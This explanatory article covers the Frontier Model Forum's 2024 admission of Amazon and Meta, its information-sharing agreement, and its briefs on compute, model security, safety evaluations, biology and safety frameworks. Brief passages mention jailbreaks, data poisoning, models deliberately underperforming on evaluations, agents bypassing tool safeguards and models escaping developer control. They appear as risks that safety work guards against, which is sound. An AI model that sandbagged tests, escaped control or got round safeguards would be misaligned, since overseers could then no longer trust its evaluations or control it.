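# The Frontier Model Forum in 2024: Amazon and Meta join, the issue briefs and the first AI Safety Fund grants

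## What the Frontier Model Forum is and how Amazon and Meta joined

On 20 May 2024 Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which the largest Western AI developers work together on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the forum in July 2023 and were its only members until then. The forum writes guidance on testing and securing advanced models, helps fund outside research, and gives members a private channel to warn one another about dangers they find. Membership is voluntary, and the forum is not a regulator.

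A frontier model, loosely defined, is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Meta released its main models this way in 2024, while Anthropic and OpenAI kept theirs on servers they controlled. A safety evaluation tests what harm a model could cause or help someone cause. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for which capabilities would trigger which safeguards.

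### Aims, leadership and money

Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders' joint statement of July 2023, set out four aims: to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with policymakers, academics and civil society, and support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer detection. By September 2024 the forum's *Our mission* page listed only the first three, with a focus on risks to public safety and critical infrastructure. The forum now concentrates on severe threats, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

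In October 2023 the founders chose Chris Meserole as the first executive director. He had run the AI and emerging technology initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The Forum's announcement, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, also introduced a research fund of more than $10 million, financed by the four firms and several philanthropic donors.

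Member fees fund the forum, and an operating board of member-firm representatives oversees it. It is a 501(c)(6) organization, a US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce rather than charities, though it has a policy against lobbying. So the companies whose models the forum is concerned about also fund it and supervise its director. The founders had planned some outside influence through an advisory board, which they promised "over the coming months" in July 2023 and again that October. In September 2024 the forum still described the board's work in the future tense. The current version of its *Our mission* page does not mention an advisory board, but that does not show whether the board ever met.

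### The admission test

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a firm has to show capability, a safety record and a willingness to contribute. The founders set out these criteria in a few lines. Four months after Amazon and Meta joined, the Forum's *Membership* page was more demanding, at least on safety.

An applicant must give evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that it reviews a model's safety throughout the model's life, and that a review can delay or suspend deployment. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations. Finally, it must commit to taking part in the forum's workshops and to funding its safety work for at least three years.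 Apart from the acknowledgement and the guidelines, the applicant shows its evidence to the forum and does not have to make it public.

The Frontier Model Forum has loosened its capability requirement since 2023, when members had to both develop and deploy frontier models. In May 2024, when it announced that Amazon and Meta had joined, it described the requirement as "actively building toward or deploying" them, which leaves room for a firm that has no frontier model of its own yet.

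The founders defined a frontier model in 2023 as a large-scale model that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Read literally, this is a strange test for membership. No model on the market can exceed the most advanced ones already there, so the definition fits only the next generation. Once a new model takes the lead, it fits at most one firm, so the four founders could not all have met it at the same time. They presumably meant to describe the future models they were worried about, more than to set a rule for sorting applicants.

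Under the later definition, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, judged on "conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments". When Amazon and Meta joined, the strongest model that had been out for a year was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. A firm would therefore have needed a model better than the original GPT-4, but could have qualified with one weaker than the leading models of the time, such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The threshold rises over time because each new leading model becomes the one to beat a year after its release. The forum said it changed the definition to include more of the firms that could contribute to its work.

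It is unclear which definition applied in May 2024. The forum's website had the new wording by September of that year, but MediaPost's trade-press report on the admissions, *Meta And Amazon Join Frontier Model Forum For AI Safety*, still quoted the old one.

### Amazon and Meta against the test

The forum said that Amazon and Meta had met its requirements, as every member must. It did not name any of their models or describe their evidence, so outsiders can judge the claim only from what the two companies had made public.

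Meta had the easier case on capability. In April 2024 it released Llama 3 with open weights, in versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and it was still training a version with more than 400 billion. By the companies' own figures, the 70-billion version scored 82.0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 86.4% for the original GPT-4, and 81.7% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, against GPT-4's 67.0%. Under the 12-month definition, it therefore met the threshold on HumanEval but fell short on MMLU. The largest version, which Meta released in July, exceeded the threshold.

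Amazon's Titan models were weaker than GPT-4, and its stronger Nova family did not appear until December 2024. But it had the money and the computing power, and Reuters had reported in November 2023 that it was training a much larger model, code-named Olympus. It also deployed models on a very large scale, and its cloud service, Bedrock, sold access to Claude 3 from Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested $4 billion. Its application was therefore sound under the membership wording "building toward or deploying", though it would have been doubtful under the 2023 wording, "develop and deploy".

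On safety, both firms could cite the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, including a pledge to help third parties find and report vulnerabilities. Meta had published a guide to responsible use alongside Llama 2, and in December 2023 it released free tools for filtering a model's outputs and for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks. Amazon published short documents on the intended uses and limits of its AI services. Neither firm had a safety framework yet; each published one in February 2025. The requirement about delaying or suspending a model is the hardest to check from outside, because an internal veto usually leaves no public record.

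The companies' statements on joining were general. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel and head of global public policy, said Amazon would work with the other members on "the science, standards, and best practices" of AI safety and security, and stressed its efforts to build safeguards into its products. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the forum would let Meta continue its work on a "safer and open AI ecosystem". The word "open" was presumably deliberate, because debate about Meta centered on openness.

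### The dispute over Meta

When the four founders announced the forum in 2023, some commentators on AI-safety discussion sites were pleased that it did not include Meta. Meta shared its model weights, and these commentators thought its leaders, unlike those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did not seem concerned about catastrophic risk. One commentator argued that Meta's absence suggested membership meant something, because the forum would have looked like a show if Meta had joined and changed nothing. The same commentator thought staying out would embarrass Meta and might push it to improve. Others were less hostile and hoped Meta would raise its standards and join later. These were quick impressions, offered without much evidence about Meta's record, and one commentator had similar doubts about Microsoft.

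The worry about open weights is still serious. A company that runs a model on its own servers can patch it, restrict it or switch it off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of those things, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The forum's requirement that a safety review be able to "suspend" deployment is therefore much weaker protection for an open-weight model, because only the review before release counts. However, open weights also let any researcher study a model without the developer's permission, which goes some way towards the independent research that the forum asks its members to support.

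The case for admitting Meta treats the forum as a channel for warnings rather than membership as a mark of approval that firms must earn. On that view, the forum needs every developer whose models could do serious harm, and a careless developer needs the warnings most. Open weights strengthen the argument, because a firm that hosts its model can still act on a warning that arrives after release, whereas Meta would have needed to hear it beforehand. This seems the better argument, since the forum's main internal work is sharing information.

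Joining the Forum did not necessarily change Meta's conduct. The published membership criteria do not cover open weights, and two months after joining, Meta released the weights of its largest model. By the 2023 commentators' standard that was a bad sign, though Meta's 2025 safety framework is some evidence to the contrary.

In 2024, MediaPost repeated an older complaint that the forum's goals lacked specifics. It added that the group's commitments sidestepped stricter rules that members of Congress had proposed.

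After two years of shared membership, the firms also lacked a common view on larger questions. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it was working with Anthropic and Google on a separate self-regulatory body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The following month Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argued that calls to slow frontier development would fail because coordination breaks down when one party does not comply, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, favours acceleration. By then Meta had announced Muse Wonder, a model it described as a match for ChatGPT and Claude. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, pointed out that Meta had not said whether it would publish the model's weights.

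### What members share

The most valuable thing Amazon and Meta gained by joining the forum is probably confidential information from the other members. The forum also publishes issue briefs, short papers that set out safety practices, but anyone can read those.

The Frontier Model Forum's founding statement promised "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing safety information among companies, governments and others. By October 2023 the firms were working on a process of responsible disclosure, a cybersecurity practice in which whoever finds a flaw tells the affected parties before making it public. The member firms did not all sign a formal information-sharing agreement until March 2025, twenty months after the founding. Part of the delay was legal, because competitors who exchange confidential information can break antitrust law. The forum had spent about a year working with the firms' experts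 and lawyers on the scope of the exchange and the protections around it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from);
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and the people behind them;
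- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

The forum had also tried out early briefings, which alerted researchers at other member firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and to OpenAI's threat reports.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum had also used the arrangement to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about biology or cybersecurity that could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It said the exchange had helped firms make their models safer. But it didn't say how many items were shared or which firms contributed, and it gave no worked example,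 so readers cannot verify the benefit. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but the forum could publish a yearly total without that risk.

The most specific account of the channel in use is Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026). It reported, from unnamed sources, that the three firms were sharing information through the forum to detect adversarial distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one in breach of the owner's terms of service. Meserole treated this as a safety problem when he testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that June. His written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), argued that copying transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the result if the copier releases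 it openly. That is a fair point, but distillation also costs the leading firms money, and they probably share information about jailbreaks less urgently.

Sharing under the agreement remains voluntary, and its formal scope is narrower than the founding promise because governments are not party to it. Meserole told the subcommittee, however, that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government. He also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows companies to tell one another, so the legal difficulty was still unresolved.

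Meserole listed the same six member firms that the forum had in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *Publications* page, with entries up to 31 July 2026, records no later admission. Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral and all the Chinese developers were therefore outside the exchange in June 2026. In its February update, the forum had said it planned to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

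## The 2024 issue briefs on compute, security, evaluations and biology

By the end of August 2024 the Frontier Model Forum had five workstreams, which are standing groups of experts from the member firms. Three covered specific dangers (biology, cyberattacks and the security of the models themselves), and two covered general methods (safety evaluations and safety frameworks). The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) no longer gives evaluations their own workstream and lists the briefs about them under safety frameworks. By 2026 the forum's website also listed a workstream on nuclear risk.

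The Frontier Model Forum published seven issue briefs in 2024:

- 2 May: how to measure training compute
- 31 July: basic security practices
- 31 July: early best practices for safety evaluations
- 8 November: the components of a safety framework, a subject tied to the commitments member firms made in Seoul
- 22 November: AI for cyber defence
- 20 December: a taxonomy of evaluations done before a model's release
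- 20 December: a taxonomy of biological safety evaluations

The compute brief came out eighteen days before Amazon and Meta joined. The forum presented each of the July briefs as the first in a series.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers use it as a rough gauge of capability, partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Neither text explained in detail which operations count.

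The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* proposed these rules:

- Every operation counts the same, whatever its numerical precision. An 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one.
- Operations repeated only to save memory do not count.
- Versions and branches that the developer discards do not count.
- Components count as one model only if the developer trained them together, at least in part. A chatbot and a separately trained safety filter are two models.
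- Approximations are acceptable if together they change the total by less than 5%.
- If several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the developer reports only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months.

The rule on repeated operations can decide which side of a legal threshold a model falls on. Take an invented model with N = 100 billion parameters and D = 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains the usual estimate. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

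6ND = 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. Storing them all takes a great deal of memory, so developers often delete them and compute them again. A developer who does this for the whole network runs a second forward pass, and the total becomes:

8ND = 8 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

Only the second total is above the EU threshold, but the finished model is the same in both cases. If compute is meant to be a proxy for capability, the forum is right to exclude recomputation.

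The other method the forum allows, multiplying the chip-days used by the chips' peak speed, produces a bigger discrepancy. Chips never run at peak speed for a whole training run, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose the invented developer has 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they average 40% of that. They need about 26 days to do 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Multiplying the same chip-days by peak speed gives 2.25 × 10²⁵, which is two and a half times the real figure and more than double the EU threshold. At the 30% utilisation that Epoch AI suggests assuming for large language models, the result would be more than three times the real figure.

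The forum said that the formula is more precise and that firms might use the hardware method for a first estimate. An overestimate also leads to too much scrutiny rather than too little. But the forum called both methods "valid", which is hard to reconcile with a 5% limit on approximations.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, described the forum as a body that "represents industry interests" and argued that its exclusions would let developers game the count. They would count everything a developer spends in developing the final system, except freely available resources and work done only to reduce risks to society, and require an itemised report. All three also have ties to an interested party, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Two held fellowships from the institute, and the third works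 there.

They worried most about distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" model. The forum's definition of a model leaves the teacher's training compute out of the student's total. In a 2025 article with Google DeepMind policy writers, Epoch AI cited DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

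In July 2025, the European Commission answered the same questions in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, agreeing with the forum on most of the disputed points.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | All equal | Not addressed | All equal |
| Recomputation | Left out | Counted | Left out |
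| Discarded work | Left out | Counted | Left out if only people learn from it |
| Training of a teacher model | Left out | Counted | Left out |
| Private synthetic data | Not addressed | Counted | Counted, including rejected samples |
| Estimate from chip time | Peak speed | Not addressed | Peak speed × utilisation |
| Permitted error | Under 5% for approximations | Reasonable estimates, with reasons | 30% |

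The hypothetical model therefore stays under the EU threshold even if its developer recomputes everything. The 30% margin matters more here, because a developer could in good faith report 9 × 10²⁴ for a model whose true total was 1.1 × 10²⁵.

Casper and colleagues praised an earlier draft of the Commission's guidance that counted teacher models. The final version leaves teacher models out, so the EU's guidance now also has the loophole that Casper and colleagues most wanted to close. Their argument is better on this point, because a good teacher adds a lot to a model's abilities and recomputation adds nothing.

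Compute has also become a weaker guide to capability since 2024, even when developers count it carefully. Epoch AI estimated in its article that when the EU drafted its law, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, used 90–99% of total training compute. Later stages now matter much more. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, against 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess was that o1 was built on GPT-4o with less than 10% more training compute, plus more thinking time per answer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) made a similar point about fine-tuning, reusing older models and spending more compute on each answer. The forum had conceded in May 2024 that thresholds based on capabilities would be preferable, and treated compute as a stopgap.

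### Protecting the models

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* applies mostly standard corporate security to this problem, as the forum acknowledged.

One of its principles is least privilege: each employee and each program gets only the access the job requires. Someone who cleans training data should not have access to the finished weights. For the most sensitive tasks, the forum recommends requiring at least two administrators to act together, so that one bribed or careless person cannot export a model. Firms should encrypt weights both in storage and in transit. Encryption protects the weights in a stolen backup, but it does less against an intruder inside the system that runs the model, where the weights normally have to be decrypted for use. In an insider-threat programme, the firm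 logs what its staff do, looks for unusual behaviour, keeps permissions up to date and trains employees to notice problems. The forum also recommends simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and independent checks for signs of an existing breach.

The forum did not say how strong an attacker these measures should stop, and this is the brief's main weakness. Two-person approval works well against one dishonest employee but much less well against an intelligence service that can break into both administrators' accounts. Two firms could follow every recommendation and still differ greatly in how well they are protected. The forum added that its advice "may not apply to all firms in all situations".

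Encryption cannot keep model weights secret once a developer has published them, as Meta did. Security still matters for open-weight developers before release, when someone could steal an untested model or tamper with it.

The promised series was slow to develop. The forum published its next briefs on protecting models in 2026, one on adversarial distillation in February and one on securing AI agents in June.

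The Frontier Model Forum's *AI for Cyber Defense*, from November 2024, is about using models to protect other systems, for instance by sorting security alerts, summarising incidents and finding software flaws. The forum warned of false alarms, missed threats and attacks on the models themselves, and recommended human oversight of automated decisions.

### Designing a safety evaluation

The results of a safety evaluation can vary widely depending on what the developer tests and what it compares the results with. The forum addressed these choices in two briefs, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* in July and *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* in December.

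A product such as a chatbot is a system made up of a model plus filters, monitoring and other safeguards. The forum recommends testing both the model and the system, and testing before and after the developer adds safeguards. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 70 out of 100 hazardous questions before safeguards and to 2 afterwards. An ordinary user can get only those 2 answers, but someone who defeats the safeguards could get closer to 70. The developer can therefore use the result from before safeguards to judge how much protection the model needs.

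Tests run before safeguards are added should draw out the model's full ability, with extra training and tools if necessary. The forum advises testers to have a particular attacker in mind, such as a thief who has the model's weights but little computing power, rather than one with unlimited resources. Developers need to repeat the tests run with safeguards in place whenever they change the safeguards, train the model further or give it a new tool.

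In its July brief, the forum said that testing the whole system was the most faithful test of a product's safety, because users of frontier systems typically cannot access the model without its safeguards. Users of open-weight models such as Meta's can, so for those models, testing before safeguards are added was more important.

Evaluators also have to choose between measuring absolute risk, which is what people can do with the model, and marginal risk, which is what the model adds to what they could already do with tools such as web search. The forum favours marginal risk in many cases, but it says absolute risk can be the better measure for problems such as bias, where the main concern may be whether a system is biased at all.

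An uplift study measures marginal risk directly. In a hypothetical study, researchers randomly assign 100 volunteers with no training in biology to two groups of 50. One group has web search, and the other has web search and the model. Both groups attempt a harmless laboratory-planning task that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. If 10 people succeed in the first group (20%) and 16 in the second (32%), the marginal risk is only the difference, 12 percentage points.

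That figure is also imprecise. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +29 points, so the result is consistent both with a model that makes no difference and with one that more than doubles the success rate. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 7 to 17 points. A finding of "no statistically significant uplift" from a small study is therefore very weak evidence that a model provides none. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report of April 2025, likewise advised caution about negative results and called for sufficiently large samples and random assignment.

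The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose the control group can also use last year's chatbots, and 14 of the 50 succeed (28%). The measured marginal risk falls to 4 points, although the new model is no less capable. If developers compare each new model with the one before it, every release can appear to add little risk while the total risk keeps growing. The 2024 briefs did not address this serious problem with marginal risk.

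Uplift studies can also overstate the danger, because researchers give participants a clear goal, and sometimes materials and a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find alone. The studies are also expensive, and the forum suggested in 2025 that periodic studies of the general level of risk might be more useful than one for every release.

The forum suggests publishing some test questions and keeping the rest private. Published questions let outside experts judge whether a test is any good, but they can leak into the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. In biology, the questions themselves may be dangerous. The forum also recommends asking for the same thing in several ways, since a small change in wording can change a model's answer. It advises testing models under both ordinary use and deliberate attack.

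The April 2025 report covered a difficulty the 2024 briefs had missed. A model may score low because it lacks an ability, but also because it refused to answer or deliberately underperformed.

### Biological evaluations

The Frontier Model Forum's second December taxonomy sorts biological safety evaluations by subject and by three methods: benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled studies. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that are easy to repeat and whose results are easy to compare across models. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and adapt as they go. Controlled studies compare people who use the model with people who don't, as in the invented example above.

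The four subjects, or "domains", run roughly from general ability to direct danger:

- scientific knowledge, meaning ordinary facts and concepts in biology;
- scientific reasoning, such as reviewing literature or interpreting a graph;
- hazardous knowledge, meaning specialised information that could help someone create a biological threat;
- automated processes, meaning work that the model can carry out itself instead of explaining to a person.

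A high score in the first domain is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, since a good biology tutor would also score well. The taxonomy helps readers see when a firm has drawn a conclusion about weapons from a test of textbook knowledge.

The forum added a list of 18 public documents that describe or mention such evaluations. Twelve involved benchmarks, but only six involved a controlled study, the method that measures marginal risk most directly. The list included work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI but nothing by Amazon or Microsoft, though the forum said the list was not exhaustive.

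In March 2025 the forum published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which sets out three levels of disclosure for firms. Under the first, firms should generally publish the research question, the general method, the participants' expertise, the main findings and the study's limitations. Under the second, they should share detailed threat scenarios and methods only with trusted parties, such as government agencies and other developers. Under the third, they should share specific weaknesses and private datasets only with those who need them to reduce the risk.

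The experts disagreed about elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. Many of them wanted firms to publish their techniques, but too few agreed, and the forum put the details in the middle tier. This is a loss for outside readers, because a report that a model failed a task means little unless they know how hard the testers tried. The forum did suggest that firms might publish a rough measure of this effort, such as the hours spent.

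Two months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compared the points at which the six firms' safety frameworks call for more scrutiny or stronger safeguards. It found that the frameworks shared a core threshold, which a model reaches if it helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological threat significantly more than other available resources do. The forum acknowledged that nobody had defined "significantly", so each developer had to use its own judgment.

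The firms' baselines differed too. Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI with the tools of 2021, while Amazon used other publicly available research and tools, with no fixed year. A fixed year keeps the baseline from shifting as tools improve, but the forum worried that it would become too rigid as the world changed, and left the question open. A fixed year still seems safer, because a firm can also report a comparison with current tools.

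The forum published a brief on safeguards against biological misuse in July 2025 and returned to the subject in July 2026 with *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*. The tools are specialised AI models and software for research and design, and many are hard to use without training. An AI agent, which can plan and operate other software, may remove that obstacle for beginners and let experts do things that were previously impractical. The forum concluded that developers should test agents and tools together, since each could look acceptable alone. It also warned that safeguards inside a single tool are probably not enough, because an agent may bypass them. The forum's 2024 taxonomy included automated work but still focused mainly on the knowledge a model contains and can provide to a person.

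### Checking a firm against the briefs

None of the briefs binds member firms, and the published membership criteria do not require firms to follow them. The briefs often recommend only that firms "consider" a practice or adopt it "when appropriate". In the 2025 technical report, the forum said it was not describing any single organization's methods, so readers cannot assume that a given member follows the forum's recommendations.

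Readers can most easily check whether a firm follows the forum's advice on evaluations, because developers usually publish a report with a major model. The public tier of the 2025 reporting brief is a good checklist, even outside biology. For an uplift study, a reader can look for the number of participants and their expertise, what the control group could use, whether the safeguards were on, and how uncertain the result is. If a report gives only a conclusion such as "low risk", the firm has not followed the forum's advice.

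Estimating a model's training compute with the formula 6ND requires its number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Meta published both for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, nearly four times the EU threshold. Developers of closed models often publish neither figure, so outsiders can only guess at the training compute.

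Security is the hardest area to check from outside the firm. The public can see whether a firm pays outsiders to report flaws and whether it has published the result of an independent audit, which the forum recommends even when no rule requires one. But only the firm and its auditors can know whether exporting the weights requires two people.

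## The Seoul commitments and the guidance on safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024, a day after Amazon and Meta joined the forum, 16 AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted. All six forum members signed, as did Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, xAI and China's Zhipu. Under the voluntary commitments, each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

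The full wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a policy database's copy of the official text. The companies promised to:

1. assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close a model is to them;
3. explain which safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds;
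4. decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all;
5. keep improving their ability to do all this;
6. assign people and resources to it inside the company;
7. publish how they are carrying it out, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit;
8. explain how outsiders take part in the checks, "if at all".

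The promise to halt in commitment 4 is the strongest of these, and it has no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether the remaining risk is below them. The preamble also lets the companies' approaches to all eight points "evolve", provided they give their reasons publicly. On a strict reading, a company could drop even the promise to halt as long as it explained why.

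### The forum's part

The Frontier Model Forum attended the summit with its member firms, as it had the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Meserole welcomed the commitments and offered to help turn them "into practice".

At the summit, governments also announced a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum offered to support the network "where and as appropriate". The Forum had joined the US institute's consortium as a founding member in February 2024.

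There is no public evidence that the forum helped draft the commitments. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, described them as "established by global AI companies in collaboration with" the two governments and did not mention the forum. In its account of its early work, the forum does not claim to have helped write them. Its member firms may well have negotiated the text, but they could have done so separately.

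After the Seoul commitments, the forum offered advice in a brief on safety frameworks, published on 8 November 2024, three months before the deadline. There were few existing frameworks to learn from. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four that September: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a start-up that had not signed in Seoul. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and published its own review of the existing ones in August 2024.

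### A framework in five steps

The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* covers five tasks: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models, reducing risks and governing the process. The forum called it a "preliminary consensus" among its members and accepted that other approaches could meet the Seoul commitments. The paper's footnotes link each task to particular commitments. An invented model, Heron, shows how the tasks fit together.

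Heron's developer first identifies risks, which addresses commitment 1. The forum recommends considering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, and working out how someone could use the model to cause harm. The developer's experts worry most about a person with a science degree who wants to make a biological weapon but lacks the practical know-how. They might also examine whether Heron could do AI research by itself or escape its developer's control. The forum did not recommend this, because it found no broad consensus on whether autonomy belonged among the risks.

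Next, the developer sets a threshold, as commitment 2 requires. It decides that Heron will need stronger safeguards if the model gives such a person significantly more help than a web search would. The forum wants firms to explain why they chose a threshold, but asks them to disclose only "as appropriate" what outside experts or governments contributed. The brief does not prevent another firm from choosing a much higher threshold.

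On the summit's second day, 27 countries agreed to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies' thresholds still differed when the Frontier Model Forum compared them in a later report on cyber risks. A model that helped a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new software flaws and automate their exploitation would reach Amazon's threshold but might not reach any of Meta's, two of which require the model to automate the attack itself, for example by breaking into a well-protected company network from start to finish. The forum admitted, as it had with the biology thresholds, that vague words such as "significant" make the firms' thresholds hard to compare.

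To meet commitments 1 and 2, the developer then has to decide how and when to assess Heron. The forum suggested, as examples, testing after every 2-fold, 4-fold or 6-fold increase in capabilities. Capability has no natural unit, so these figures make more sense as multiples of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had used the same three multiples of effective compute in their first frameworks. During a hundredfold increase, a firm that tests at every doubling tests six times, while one that tests at every sixfold increase tests only twice and has far more room to pass a threshold without noticing.

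Suppose a test partway through training shows that Heron has passed its threshold. In line with commitments 3, 4 and 5, the developer had planned to tighten security for the model's weights and add a filter that blocks dangerous answers about biology. The security is ready, but the filter still misses a third of the test attacks. The forum expects a firm in this position to commit to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" until its safeguards work. So the developer holds Heron back, improves the filter, repeats the tests and releases the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. If no filter could make the risk acceptable, commitment 4 requires the developer to give up the model.

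The forum's phrase "such as restricting" is weaker than the Seoul wording about not developing or deploying a model at all. In the brief's summary table, the forum asks for a commitment to pause development "or deployment to the public". The developer could therefore delay Heron's release but keep training it, or let its own staff use it. That would leave dangers in place, because a thief could steal the model, or a malicious employee could misuse it, before any public launch.

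The final task, governance, corresponds to commitments 6, 7 and 8, and is the one on which the forum asked least of firms. Firms "may" list the measures that make their staff follow the framework, and they should describe internal and external oversight "as appropriate". The guidance doesn't require an outsider to confirm that Heron's filter works, and it allows the manager who promised customers a launch date to approve the release. The forum left outside checks to later papers.

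The Frontier Model Forum published those papers slowly. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page dates a brief on thresholds to 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline and too late to shape most firms' first frameworks. The forum then published technical reports on capability assessments in April and on risk categories and thresholds in June. Third-party assessment was last on the list of planned subjects when the forum introduced the series.

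### Which companies kept the deadline

All six member firms published a framework on time, though three of them had done so before the forum gave any advice. The table combines the dates of their first frameworks with a comparison from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which describes the versions in force in December 2025.

| Firm | First framework | Main threats covered in December 2025 | Conditions for halting development |
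|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Yes |
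| Amazon | February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | No |
| Meta | February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | Yes |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Yes |

All six had conditions for halting deployment. All but Meta went beyond the forum's brief by covering some form of autonomy or automated research.

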